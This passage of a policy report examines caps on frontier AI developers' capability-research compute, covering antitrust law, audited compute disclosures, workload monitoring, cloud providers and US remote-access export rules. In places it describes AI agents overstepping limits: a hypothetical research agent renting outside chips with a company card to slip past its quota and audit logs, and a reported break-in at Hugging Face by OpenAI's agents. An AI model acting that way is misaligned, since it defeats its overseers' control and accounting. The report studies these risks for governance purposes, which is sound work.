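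One of the experts also doubted that agencies could accept safety as a defence. In the 1978 *National Society of Professional Engineers* case, a professional society argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that as a justification for restraining competition. If the same reasoning applies to AI, companies would have to show that a cap helps competition, and evidence that it prevents a catastrophe might not count.

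The Justice Department could offer guidance in a business review letter, telling companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Such a letter doesn't stop private customers from suing, and private customers brought the September case. This seems to be the best argument for an exemption, since a company might get the government's approval and still face years in court.

How much legal protection companies need depends on what they want to do together. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect joint work on security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several legal ways to do collective safety work, which offer different degrees of protection. Even if Miller is right about most safety work, companies could still need protection for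 a cap, because agreeing to do less research is much harder to defend than sharing a warning about an attack.

Passing an antitrust exemption is also politically difficult. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt. The same month, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

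A cap could protect the leading companies from competition, as critics charge, but that depends largely on which companies it covers. If every company may use up to 20 percent of its compute for capability research, the company with the most compute can do the most research, and a smaller one can't catch up by putting 90 percent of its chips into research. But if the cap covers only the leading companies, smaller ones can catch up faster than they could without it.

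A law imposing the cap would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation partly for this reason and partly because, in the expert's view, the major developers have already shown that they lack the right incentives. A company could also adopt a cap by itself and publish the results, though the September lawsuit cites even public statements as evidence of an agreement.

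### What would the companies agree to?

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so its opponents attack plans that its supporters don't hold. Pacing could mean a fixed cap, but IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers.

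A conditional rule slows research only when there is a reason to, but it is harder for competitors to trust. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) notes that one company might have to slow down while another didn't, or might have to slow down one week and not the next. If company A sees company B using 60 percent of its compute for capability research, A has to find out whether B is cheating or is still below the threshold that triggers the slowdown. With a fixed cap of 20 percent, A would know at once that B was cheating.

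Lifland argues that nearly every version requires an auditor to check that the compute it can see matches what the company reports, and that the company has no other compute. This applies even to rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a company must wait some months after training its newest model before using it for research, an auditor has to check that no hidden chips are running that model.

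Lifland also opposes rules that only delay large training runs. Researchers could keep improving their methods during the delay, and progress would jump when the runs resumed. A company could obey such a rule and still build a large lead over its competitors.

### From a log to a percentage

Dean and Larsen propose to address the checking problem with a regular, audited report on how each company uses its compute. The report starts with their log of every job, which for research would also include the code and datasets. For customers' requests, the log would include the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange was later used in training.

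The company would also keep transcripts of its models' work, except where it has promised a customer not to store them. For those customers, auditors could see that an account used a million tokens, but not whether it belonged to a bank summarising contracts or to someone designing AI experiments.

The next step is to convert all the chips to one unit, and the unit chosen can decide whether a company complies. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 newer chips, and uses 28,000 of the newer ones for capability research. If a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, based on raw operations, research uses 20 percent of the company's compute. If it counts as 5, because it runs agents five times as fast, research uses 23 percent. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo this calculation.

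A developer's reported research share also depends on what counts toward its total compute. Epoch AI finds it debatable whether that total should include chips that cloud partners use to sell the developer's models. If those chips make up a tenth of the total, leaving them out raises a reported research share from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

The company then sorts its jobs into capability research and everything else, which is the hardest step. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work as idle, and in their example these make up 7 percent of compute. If a company reported using 20 percent of its compute for capability research but secretly used all the idle compute for it too, the real figure would be 27 percent.

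Idle time is also hard to define within research. According to Epoch AI, experiments use chips less fully than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Suppose a cap limits researchers to 20 percent of a company's chips, and those chips sit idle 30 percent of the time. The company could report 14 percent as research and 6 percent as idle, then give researchers more chips until their active use reached 20 percent. They would then hold nearly 29 percent of the cluster. Counting all the chips a team holds toward the cap, busy or not, would prevent this and be easier to audit.

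### Publishing and auditing

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. In the two-company example, that is frequent enough to make cheating a bad bet unless the prize is very large or the cheating doesn't show up in the report.

Each report would include the company's methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company doesn't count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be picked. In Dean and Larsen's example, this non-capability category gets 11 percent of the company's compute after the cap. If 6 of those 11 percentage points were really hidden capability research, more than half of the category would be mislabelled, and a random sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of it. If only 2 percent of the category were mislabelled,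 the sample would have about a 45 percent chance of including a mislabelled project. The sample works only if the descriptions are honest and a reader can recognise capability research from them.

A false report should also have consequences. Dean and Larsen would first make the reports part of the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish. They would later move the reports into financial filings or a dedicated regulation, with stronger penalties. They expect executives who are liable for a number to check it carefully themselves. That would help against mistakes and employees who hide work from their managers, but much less against executives who decide to lie.

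The auditor might also not be ready in time, or not be independent of the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, a year after Dean and Larsen's illustrative cap starts. Stan also reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used credits paid for by OpenAI, the company under investigation. One investigation has cost $400,000 in tokens, and auditing five companies every two weeks could cost far more. If the companies pay the auditor directly, the auditor depends on them, so it would be safer for a regulator to collect a levy and distribute the money.

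Auditing could ease part of the antitrust problem. Competitors that regularly exchange details of their capacity and research plans invite suspicion, but they could instead give those details to an auditor and publish only broad percentages.

### What counts as capability research?

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The restriction should still work when companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

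Counting everything a company does as capability research would pass all three, but then the company couldn't move compute to safety research or to customers. Each exception makes the definition more useful and easier to abuse. Some common kinds of work show why:

| Job | Reason not to count it | Reason to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to admit its mistakes | The model misleads people less often | The same data may make training more effective |
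| Testing whether a model can hack | The company learns of a danger before release | The scores show which training method worked best |
| Making a model cheaper to run | Customers get more service | Research agents can do more on the same chips |
| Answering a customer | It is an ordinary sale | The company may train on the exchange later |

Suppose a safety team spends 5,000 GPU-hours on the first job. Three months later, other researchers find that the team's data also makes ordinary training 5 percent more efficient. Under Dean and Larsen's rule for mixed work, the job was capability research, but nobody knew that when the company published its report for those two weeks.

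The company could correct the old report, or count the 5,000 GPU-hours against its current capability budget when it first uses the data in training. The second option is simple and gives auditors a clear event to look for, but it wouldn't undo the gain. On a training run of 86 million GPU-hours, a 5 percent improvement is worth about 4 million GPU-hours, or 800 times the amount counted.

Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little compute as negligible. That is sensible for estimating shares of compute, since 5,000 GPU-hours hardly changes the total. But as the optimiser Muon shows, a small experiment can matter a great deal, and that would be true even if compute were logged perfectly.

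The hacking test is a little easier, because the company can control who sees the results. If only the safety team and the people who approve releases see them, the test does little for capabilities. If everyone designing the next training run sees the scores, the test should probably count. An auditor can check access permissions more easily than researchers' intentions.

In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. This makes cheating harder, but a project that mixes safety and capability research then competes for the same capped budget as projects that do nothing for safety, and a manager who has to choose will often pick the one that improves the product most. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear accounting creates loopholes, but they also want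 accounting rules not to discourage companies from reducing risk. They were writing about legal thresholds for individual models, but the same conflict arises here. A strict rule would probably discourage some of the most practical safety methods, many of which also make models more useful.

Westover and Sheffield's simpler fallback is to drop the exceptions for safety research and product development if they prove too hard to judge. An auditor would then mostly have to separate a company's internal work from its service to customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, that would mean a cap of 31 percent on all research, instead of 20 percent on capability research and 11 percent for the rest. By the square-root rule, a company that stopped its safety research could do capability research about 24 percent faster than under the original cap. The fallback would therefore need a separate minimum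 for safety research, and the auditor would again have to judge which research counts as safety.

### An error of 6 percent

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a cap that slowed research would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not a trial result.

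If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 20 percent for capability research could be using 26 percent. By the square-root rule, its research would be about 14 percent faster than the cap allows. A company that ignored the cap and stayed at 66 percent would be 82 percent faster. An audit that accurate would remove most of the gain from cheating. A regulator who wanted to be sure that nobody exceeded 20 percent could set the cap at 14 percent, but this would also limit honest companies to 14 percent.

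The estimate depends on both parts of Lifland's test. Dean and Larsen worry most about compute outside the company's accounts and capability research labeled as something else. An auditor who reads every log will still miss research on chips the logs don't cover, though invoices, power use and cloud records could reveal some of those chips. Lifland adds that a company might use another company's models to do research, which would appear in the other company's accounts as service to a customer.

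Both problems can arise without an executive lying. Once a company has a target, its staff have a reason to resolve every doubtful case in the company's favour. A team might call its project "product reliability" because that is partly true, and its manager might not look further. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company is not using outside compute or mislabelling work, since a specific false statement is easier to prosecute than a misleading total.

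### Measuring the chips directly

Auditors may not want to rely on a company's logs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check a GPU's workload from outside the chip. A sensor measured the electric current a GPU drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and running a model (inference). A program learned the current's pattern during permitted work, which was idling and inference, and raised an alarm when the pattern changed.

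The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short periods of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the program caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced false alarms that often, auditors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips or alarms.

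The bigger weakness is the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. If the recording leaves out idle time, the error is obvious because the monitor raises an alarm for nearly all idle time. But if the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and miss it later, with no sign of a problem. An auditor therefore has to supervise the recording.

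Even with a clean recording, this method only distinguishes training from inference, which is part of what a cap requires. Safety research also involves training models, and much capability research consists of inference, including all of the agents' reasoning. The current can show that the company misdescribed a job in the log, but not why anyone ran it.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic tool with a similar role, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing rules. An auditor could use them to confirm which model served a customer, but they would not reveal undeclared chips.

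David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that technical verification tools aren't ready to deploy. If a cap began in January 2027, auditors would have to rely mainly on logs, invoices and interviews.

### Other signs of automation

A company could stay under a cap while AI took over more and more of the research within it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes metrics that would show this. They measure how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

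The metrics include how a company divides its compute, how many researchers it has, how they spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often those systems subvert people's instructions or controls. Another metric is the capital share of research spending. A company that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff has a capital share of 80 percent, if those are its only costs. If the share rises to 90 percent, machines may be replacing people, or the company may be running larger experiments.

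Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none is reliable alone. Suppose a company keeps capability research at 20 percent of its compute for a year. Meanwhile, its researchers halve the time they spend reviewing experiments, and agents gain permission to approve jobs of up to 1,000 GPU-hours. The company has kept to the cap, but people control much less of the research than before.

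A company can track headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively easily. Checking afterwards how many of the agents' errors human reviewers missed takes far more work, but it would be better evidence of whether people are still in control.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect some of the metrics confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets and help governments see how fast automation is spreading, but it would do little to sustain a cap, because companies couldn't tell whether their competitors were complying. If three companies of equal size report using an average of 25 percent of their compute for capability research, all three might be at 25 percent, or two might be at 20 and the third at 35. A regulator who saw each company's figures could solve this by announcing only which companies had complied, provided the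 companies trusted the regulator.

### Disclosure without an auditor

So far, companies have published information about their compute without this kind of audit. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and asks what a meaningful independent evaluation would require. An outside team that works by invitation can test the evidence the company gives it but can't rule out that there is more to find.

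An unaudited disclosure can still be useful because it commits a company to a specific claim, which employees can compare with what they see at work and later auditors can check against old logs. A false disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits if it appears in share-offering documents, where Anthropic already divides the cost of its compute between research and customers.

The definitions have to be clear, however. When Anthropic published its percentages for one week in July, two news outlets disagreed about what one of the figures measured. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would need to know what the numerator and denominator included, and whether the method had changed since the previous report.

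Outsiders can also check a company's disclosure against its sales. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers' share of compute rises from 19 to 51 percent. A company that made that change should be selling far more service, and its revenue should rise steeply unless its prices fall. If it claimed to have cut capability research but still used 66 percent of its compute for it, it would have trouble explaining why its sales hadn't grown. A company that reported 20 percent and used 26 could easily attribute the resulting revenue shortfall to lower prices.

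## Would a cap hold across cloud providers and borders?

Cloud providers can help an auditor find chips that a developer's log leaves out, because they own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use and keep their own records of who rented what. Those records are good evidence of how much compute a developer uses, because the developer can't easily falsify them, but they are much weaker evidence of what the compute is for.

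### Who controls rented chips?

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's main providers in 2026 as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, then added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $15 billion a year, covers part of the Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

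A cloud provider controls the building, the power and the network, and can stop all of a developer's work by cutting off its access, even if it doesn't know what the work is. The developer chooses the code and data and decides which of its own jobs run first, so it can set a quota for its research agents without the provider knowing.

Google and SpaceXAI also compete with Anthropic. If the three companies agreed to a cap, Google and SpaceXAI would already have records of part of Anthropic's compute use. But they would also have a commercial reason to accuse Anthropic of cheating, so it would be safer for a regulator to decide when a provider must cut off a customer.

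Some developers, such as Google DeepMind, get compute from a parent company that owns data centres. Any rule for providers would have to cover these parent companies too, or they could avoid the checks by claiming to have no customer. But a parent company's records of its own lab are weaker evidence than an independent provider's.

### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, set out the idea of using cloud providers as intermediaries between AI companies and governments. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Providers would protect the chips and models, keep records, check what customers tell regulators, and restrict customers who break the rules. They already have most of the necessary records, because they need them to send bills and keep their machines working:

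| Record | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often, with false details |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether a job looks like training or inference | Partly, but the job will probably run more slowly |
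| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, in more detail | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and training settings | Much more about what the job does | Providers don't normally see these |

A large training run is fairly easy to recognise because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. Serving customers, by contrast, involves a constant stream of outside requests.

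Smaller jobs are harder to classify. Heim and colleagues cite a program trained on more than 3,000 jobs that could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even 95 percent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a week, 100 of them break a rule, and the program correctly classifies 95 percent of both the jobs that break a rule and those that don't. It flags 95 of the 100, along with 495 jobs that break no rule, so only about one flag in six is correct.

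Kimpson's later test with a current sensor did much better at telling training from inference, but it covered only a single GPU.

A bigger mismatch with a cap on research is that Heim and colleagues designed their proposal to find huge training runs. They suggest ignoring the vast majority of jobs, including most of those that research agents run. Under their proposal, 1,890 experiments of 64 GPU-hours each would never attract a provider's attention.

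But a provider can add up the hours those experiments use without classifying them. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version multiplies the speed of the chips a customer rents by the rental time, which gives an upper limit on the customer's computing. More precise versions use measurements from the chips. This total may be the most useful information a provider can supply for a cap.

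Providers may eventually learn more about customers' jobs without reading their code. Some chips have a protected area that can produce a signed statement about a job, for example that it used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for checking AI companies' claims. Even if it works, the statement can show which data a team used but not whether the team wanted a safer model or a more capable one.

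### A developer with three providers

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 identical chips from each of three providers, and a law lets it use up to 20 percent of its compute for research. For simplicity, assume each provider can recognise research perfectly. The table shows what each provider sees in two different weeks.

| | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
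| Research share in week 1 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Research share in week 2 | 15% | 15% | 60% | 30% |

The developer keeps to the cap in week 1 and breaks it in week 2, but none of the providers can tell. A and B never see more than 20 percent. C sees 60 percent in both weeks, and would be wrong to report the developer in week 1.

The law could instead apply the 20 percent limit at each provider separately. Then the developer's total could never exceed 20 percent, and the providers wouldn't have to share anything. But the developer could use only 2,000 chips for research at any one provider, so its largest experiment would be a third the size of the one it could run at C in week 1. This might appeal to a regulator who wants to limit large experiments. Otherwise the rule is wasteful, because developers have good reasons to do research on one kind of cluster and serve customers from another.

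If a developer uses several cloud providers, someone has to combine their records. Each provider could send a regulator each customer's total compute use each week, using the same unit for different chips and the same name for a customer and its subsidiaries. Heim and colleagues also want standardized reporting, so that developers can't escape a rule by splitting their work among providers.

The providers' totals still wouldn't show how much of the compute went to research. For that, the regulator needs the developer's own records, which can include the purpose of each job. The regulator can then compare those records with the providers' totals to see whether any hours are missing. In the example, the three providers bill for 5.04 million GPU-hours a week. If the developer's records cover only 4.5 million, the developer has to explain the other 540,000, which is more than half of what the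 cap allows for research.

This check fails if a fourth provider doesn't report. Suppose the developer keeps to 6,000 research chips at C, but a subsidiary rents another 3,000 for research from a small foreign provider. The recorded research share is 20 percent, but the true share is 27 percent.

A developer could stay under a compute threshold by splitting a training run across cloud providers, much as people break up a large payment so that no part is big enough for the bank to report. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs at the level of 10^26 operations. A developer could do a third of a run that size at one provider, save the model, and continue at two others in turn, so that each provider would count only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed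 in total, since the high speed would stand out at all three providers.

That wouldn't help with small experiments. Agents could run 630 at each of three providers instead of 1,890 at one and lose almost nothing, because separate experiments don't need to exchange data while they run.

### When an agent rents the chips

So far, the developer's staff have rented the chips. But many cloud companies will rent chips to anyone with an account and a valid card, so a research agent with both could rent them by itself.

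Suppose a researcher gives an agent a company card with a $10,000 limit to buy datasets. The agent uses up its compute quota, then rents H100s with the card. At $2.50 an hour, it gets 4,000 GPU-hours, enough for 62 modest experiments. These experiments don't go through the company's scheduler, so they don't count against the agent's quota or appear in the log that the company shows its auditor.

An agent can't be sued or fined, so someone else has to be responsible. The obvious candidate is the company, which gave the agent a payment card and internet access and could have limited both. A cap should count all the compute that a company's agents rent, whether or not anyone approved it. If the company were responsible only for rentals it knew about, its managers would have a reason not to monitor what its agents rent.

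The provider should have some duty too, but probably a smaller one. It can ask for the name of a person or company responsible for the account, and refuse an agent that has none. Heim and colleagues describe stricter checks from banking that try to identify the people who ultimately own or control a customer. These could in principle trace an agent to its operator, but Heim and colleagues would reserve thorough checks for customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model. An agent that spent $500 at each of 20 providers would get the same 4,000 GPU-hours and look like a hobbyist to each provider.

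Responsibility is less clear when the operator isn't an AI developer. If a freelancer uses a commercial agent to rent chips and test a new optimiser, the freelancer is the cloud provider's customer. The company that made the agent has only sold some inference, and its own research compute hasn't changed. Responsibility is also unclear when an agent uses a stolen card. The cardholder shouldn't be responsible, and the provider may be unable to find out who was running the agent.

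Preventing these rentals is easier than assigning blame for them. A company can keep payment details away from its research agents, block the websites where they could open an account, and have an employee approve every new supplier. Instructions alone may not keep agents inside the systems they are supposed to use, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Compute outside the leading companies

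A cap that covers only the leading developers would leave most of the world's AI compute uncapped, at least for now. In Epoch AI's main scenario, working chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30 percent of the total, depending on how long new chips take to install. Google and Meta owned about a third of all AI compute, but their AI labs may have used only half of that, or roughly 15 percent of the total. The five developers together therefore probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

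Even if this tentative estimate is somewhat too low, there is far more compute outside the five developers than a research group would need. In the earlier invented example, the agents' quota is 720 chips running continuously. If these are H100s, that is less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 million or more outside the five developers. Renting them at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $300,000 a week.

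Most of that compute already has a use. Epoch AI thinks it goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies that run openly released models, and to AI for recommendations, images, biology and robotics. An outside group would have to outbid these users, and rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. The group would also lack the leading companies' unreleased models and much of their unpublished knowledge. It could more easily make a discovery that needs little compute, as the contestants who invented Muon did.

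A cap could also help outside researchers. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers end up with 51 percent of the capped company's compute. If those customers used a tenth of their share for their own AI research, about 5 percent of the company's compute would support research that the cap doesn't count, on top of the 20 percent that it does. Tracing that research would require the kind of customer records that Dean and Larsen propose.

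The leading developers' share of the world's compute may rise quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled each year. Anthropic's was probably growing even faster, and both companies have the revenue and funding to keep outbidding others. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the total and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

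If compute becomes concentrated in a few companies, a cap on those companies will cover most of the compute that matters, and another provider with thousands of spare chips will be harder to find. A strict cap might prevent some of this concentration, since a company that can't use new chips for research has less reason to outbid others for them.

### The US rule on remote access

Governments have more experience limiting who may have advanced chips than limiting research. The US has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a supplier has needed a licence since November 2023 to export the chips to a company headquartered in China, even if they go to a subsidiary in another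 country.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. So a supplier needed a licence to sell a single H100 to a Chinese company's office in Singapore, but a data centre in Malaysia could rent thousands to the same company without one.

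In January 2026, the US began to consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of refusing them. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the buyer to screen its own customers, so that people the US has barred from getting the chips can't use them remotely. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) notes that the checks cover both customers and end users, particularly those with links to foreign militaries.

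A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) describes its aim as bringing the limits on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main conditions. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows that:

- a data centre will use the chips;
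- the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies;
- those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The licence covers moving the chips, not renting them out. But the rule also applies to later transfers, including when a data centre that already has the chips starts renting to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. This gives the US influence over foreign data centres because they need American technology to expand.

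The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. It is equivalent to about 300 of the newer GB200s, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

That is a small number for training a frontier model but a useful one for research. The 720 chips in the invented example would fall just below it. As Morrison Foerster describe the rule, the threshold also applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked closely enough to work as one. If that is right, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, 2,100 in total, without exceeding the threshold at any of them, provided the data centres had no other Chinese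 customers. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, but its agents could run thousands of small experiments. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster highlight the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites as issues for companies to raise.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS worries that buyers may pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are largely exempt from this requirement.

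### The effect on Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Beijing-based developer of the Kimi models, depends partly on chips it rents abroad. Two weeks before the rule took effect, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that the company was looking for chips in Europe. After the US announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

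In late November, renting a B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, cost $7.19 an hour. At that price, $150 million would pay for about 2,400 of them for a year, or 800 for three years. Either number would be well above the threshold. The length of the deal and the price Moonshot agreed to pay aren't public.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to predict a large effect. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen.

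Still, the prediction is plausible. By Greenblatt's formula, losing nearly four-fifths of its experiment compute would halve the pace of Moonshot's research. Releases also depend on large training runs, which would take twice as long if Moonshot lost half of its training chips. Outsiders don't know how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad, so they can't say which of these cases is closer to the truth.

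At a second Chinese developer, Z.AI, the effects of compute are hard to separate from those of other limits. Z.AI had planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). The new rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs as well as others three or four times the size. If so, better design made up for some of the compute it lacked, but the developer's own comparison is weak evidence.

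Distillation could also weaken a cap on American companies. A competitor outside the cap can distill their models to get some of the benefit of their research without repeating the experiments, so even a small amount of outside compute may produce more progress than expected from the GPU-hours alone.

Chips that Chinese companies can't rent are still available to other customers. The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of a B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, though the fall may have had other causes. If American developers rent the chips, the rule will move compute from one country's research to another's without reducing the total.

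### Limits on customers and limits on research

Under the US rule, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and how much compute the customer gets. Both are hard to establish when a customer hides behind a front company, but the provider can investigate them without reading any code. The rule mostly ignores what customers do with the chips. A Chinese laboratory's compute counts towards the threshold in the same way whether the laboratory is trying to catch models lying or training them to hack, and an American company can do either on any number of chips.

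A cap on capability research, by contrast, lets a developer buy as much compute as it can afford but limits how much of it goes to that research. Cloud providers are worst at seeing what their customers use compute for.

The US rule has an exception for commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which videos or advertisements people see. Anyone relying on it has to know that a customer is running a recommender and not developing a chatbot. This may be hard to check from outside, because some recommenders are now large transformers, the same basic design as a language model.

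A law could avoid part of the problem by making each developer rent its chips under two accounts, one for research and one for serving customers. In the three-provider example, the research accounts could hold at most 6,000 of the 30,000 chips. Providers would only have to count the chips in each account and watch the customer account for signs of training. They could also block direct connections between the two, so that research agents couldn't use the customer account for their reasoning. A developer might still send its agents' requests over the internet disguised as a customer's, so an auditor would have to look for unusually large accounts among the developer's customers. Like Westover and Sheffield's fallback, this would limit safety research too.

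The law could also apply to the company's operations abroad, as US export controls apply to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. An American developer that moved its experiments to Europe would then still be under the cap. Enforcing this would require records from European providers, and European governments might not want to help slow research that brings in business. Heim and colleagues think oversight of providers will work only if many countries adopt it, since customers can otherwise move to countries that haven't.

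An American cap wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The remote-access rule might make the cap easier for American companies to accept, because a competitor that releases models half as often is less likely to overtake them during a slowdown. But the rule also gives China a stronger reason to make its own advanced chips, which American export controls would do little to restrict.

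## Is compute a stronger lever than the alternatives?

Export controls and research caps both target compute, partly because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the standard case for this. They rated compute, data, algorithms and talent on four properties:

- detectability: a large cluster can fill a building the size of several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes;
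- excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it;
- quantifiability: people can count chips and measure their speed;
- concentrated supply: one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML makes.

Compute got a high rating on all four, and no other input got a high rating on any. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but the contrast with algorithms is hard to dispute. Two people can't use the same GPU-hour, but once someone publishes a training method, anyone can copy it for almost nothing and any number of people can use it at once. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

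### What carries over inside a company

Sastry and colleagues wrote mostly about governments and chips. A manager who divides compute among teams and agents has some of the same advantages.

Excludability carries over best. The manager can close an account or lower a quota, and GPU-hours used by one team are unavailable to everyone else. This holds for research agents only while they can't bypass the scheduler or rent chips elsewhere.

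Compute use is in one way easier to detect inside a company. A government finds large clusters by their size and power use but can easily miss small ones, while a company's scheduler records a 64-GPU-hour job as reliably as a huge one. But neither satellite images nor scheduler records show what the work is for. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre doesn't identify the models in it.

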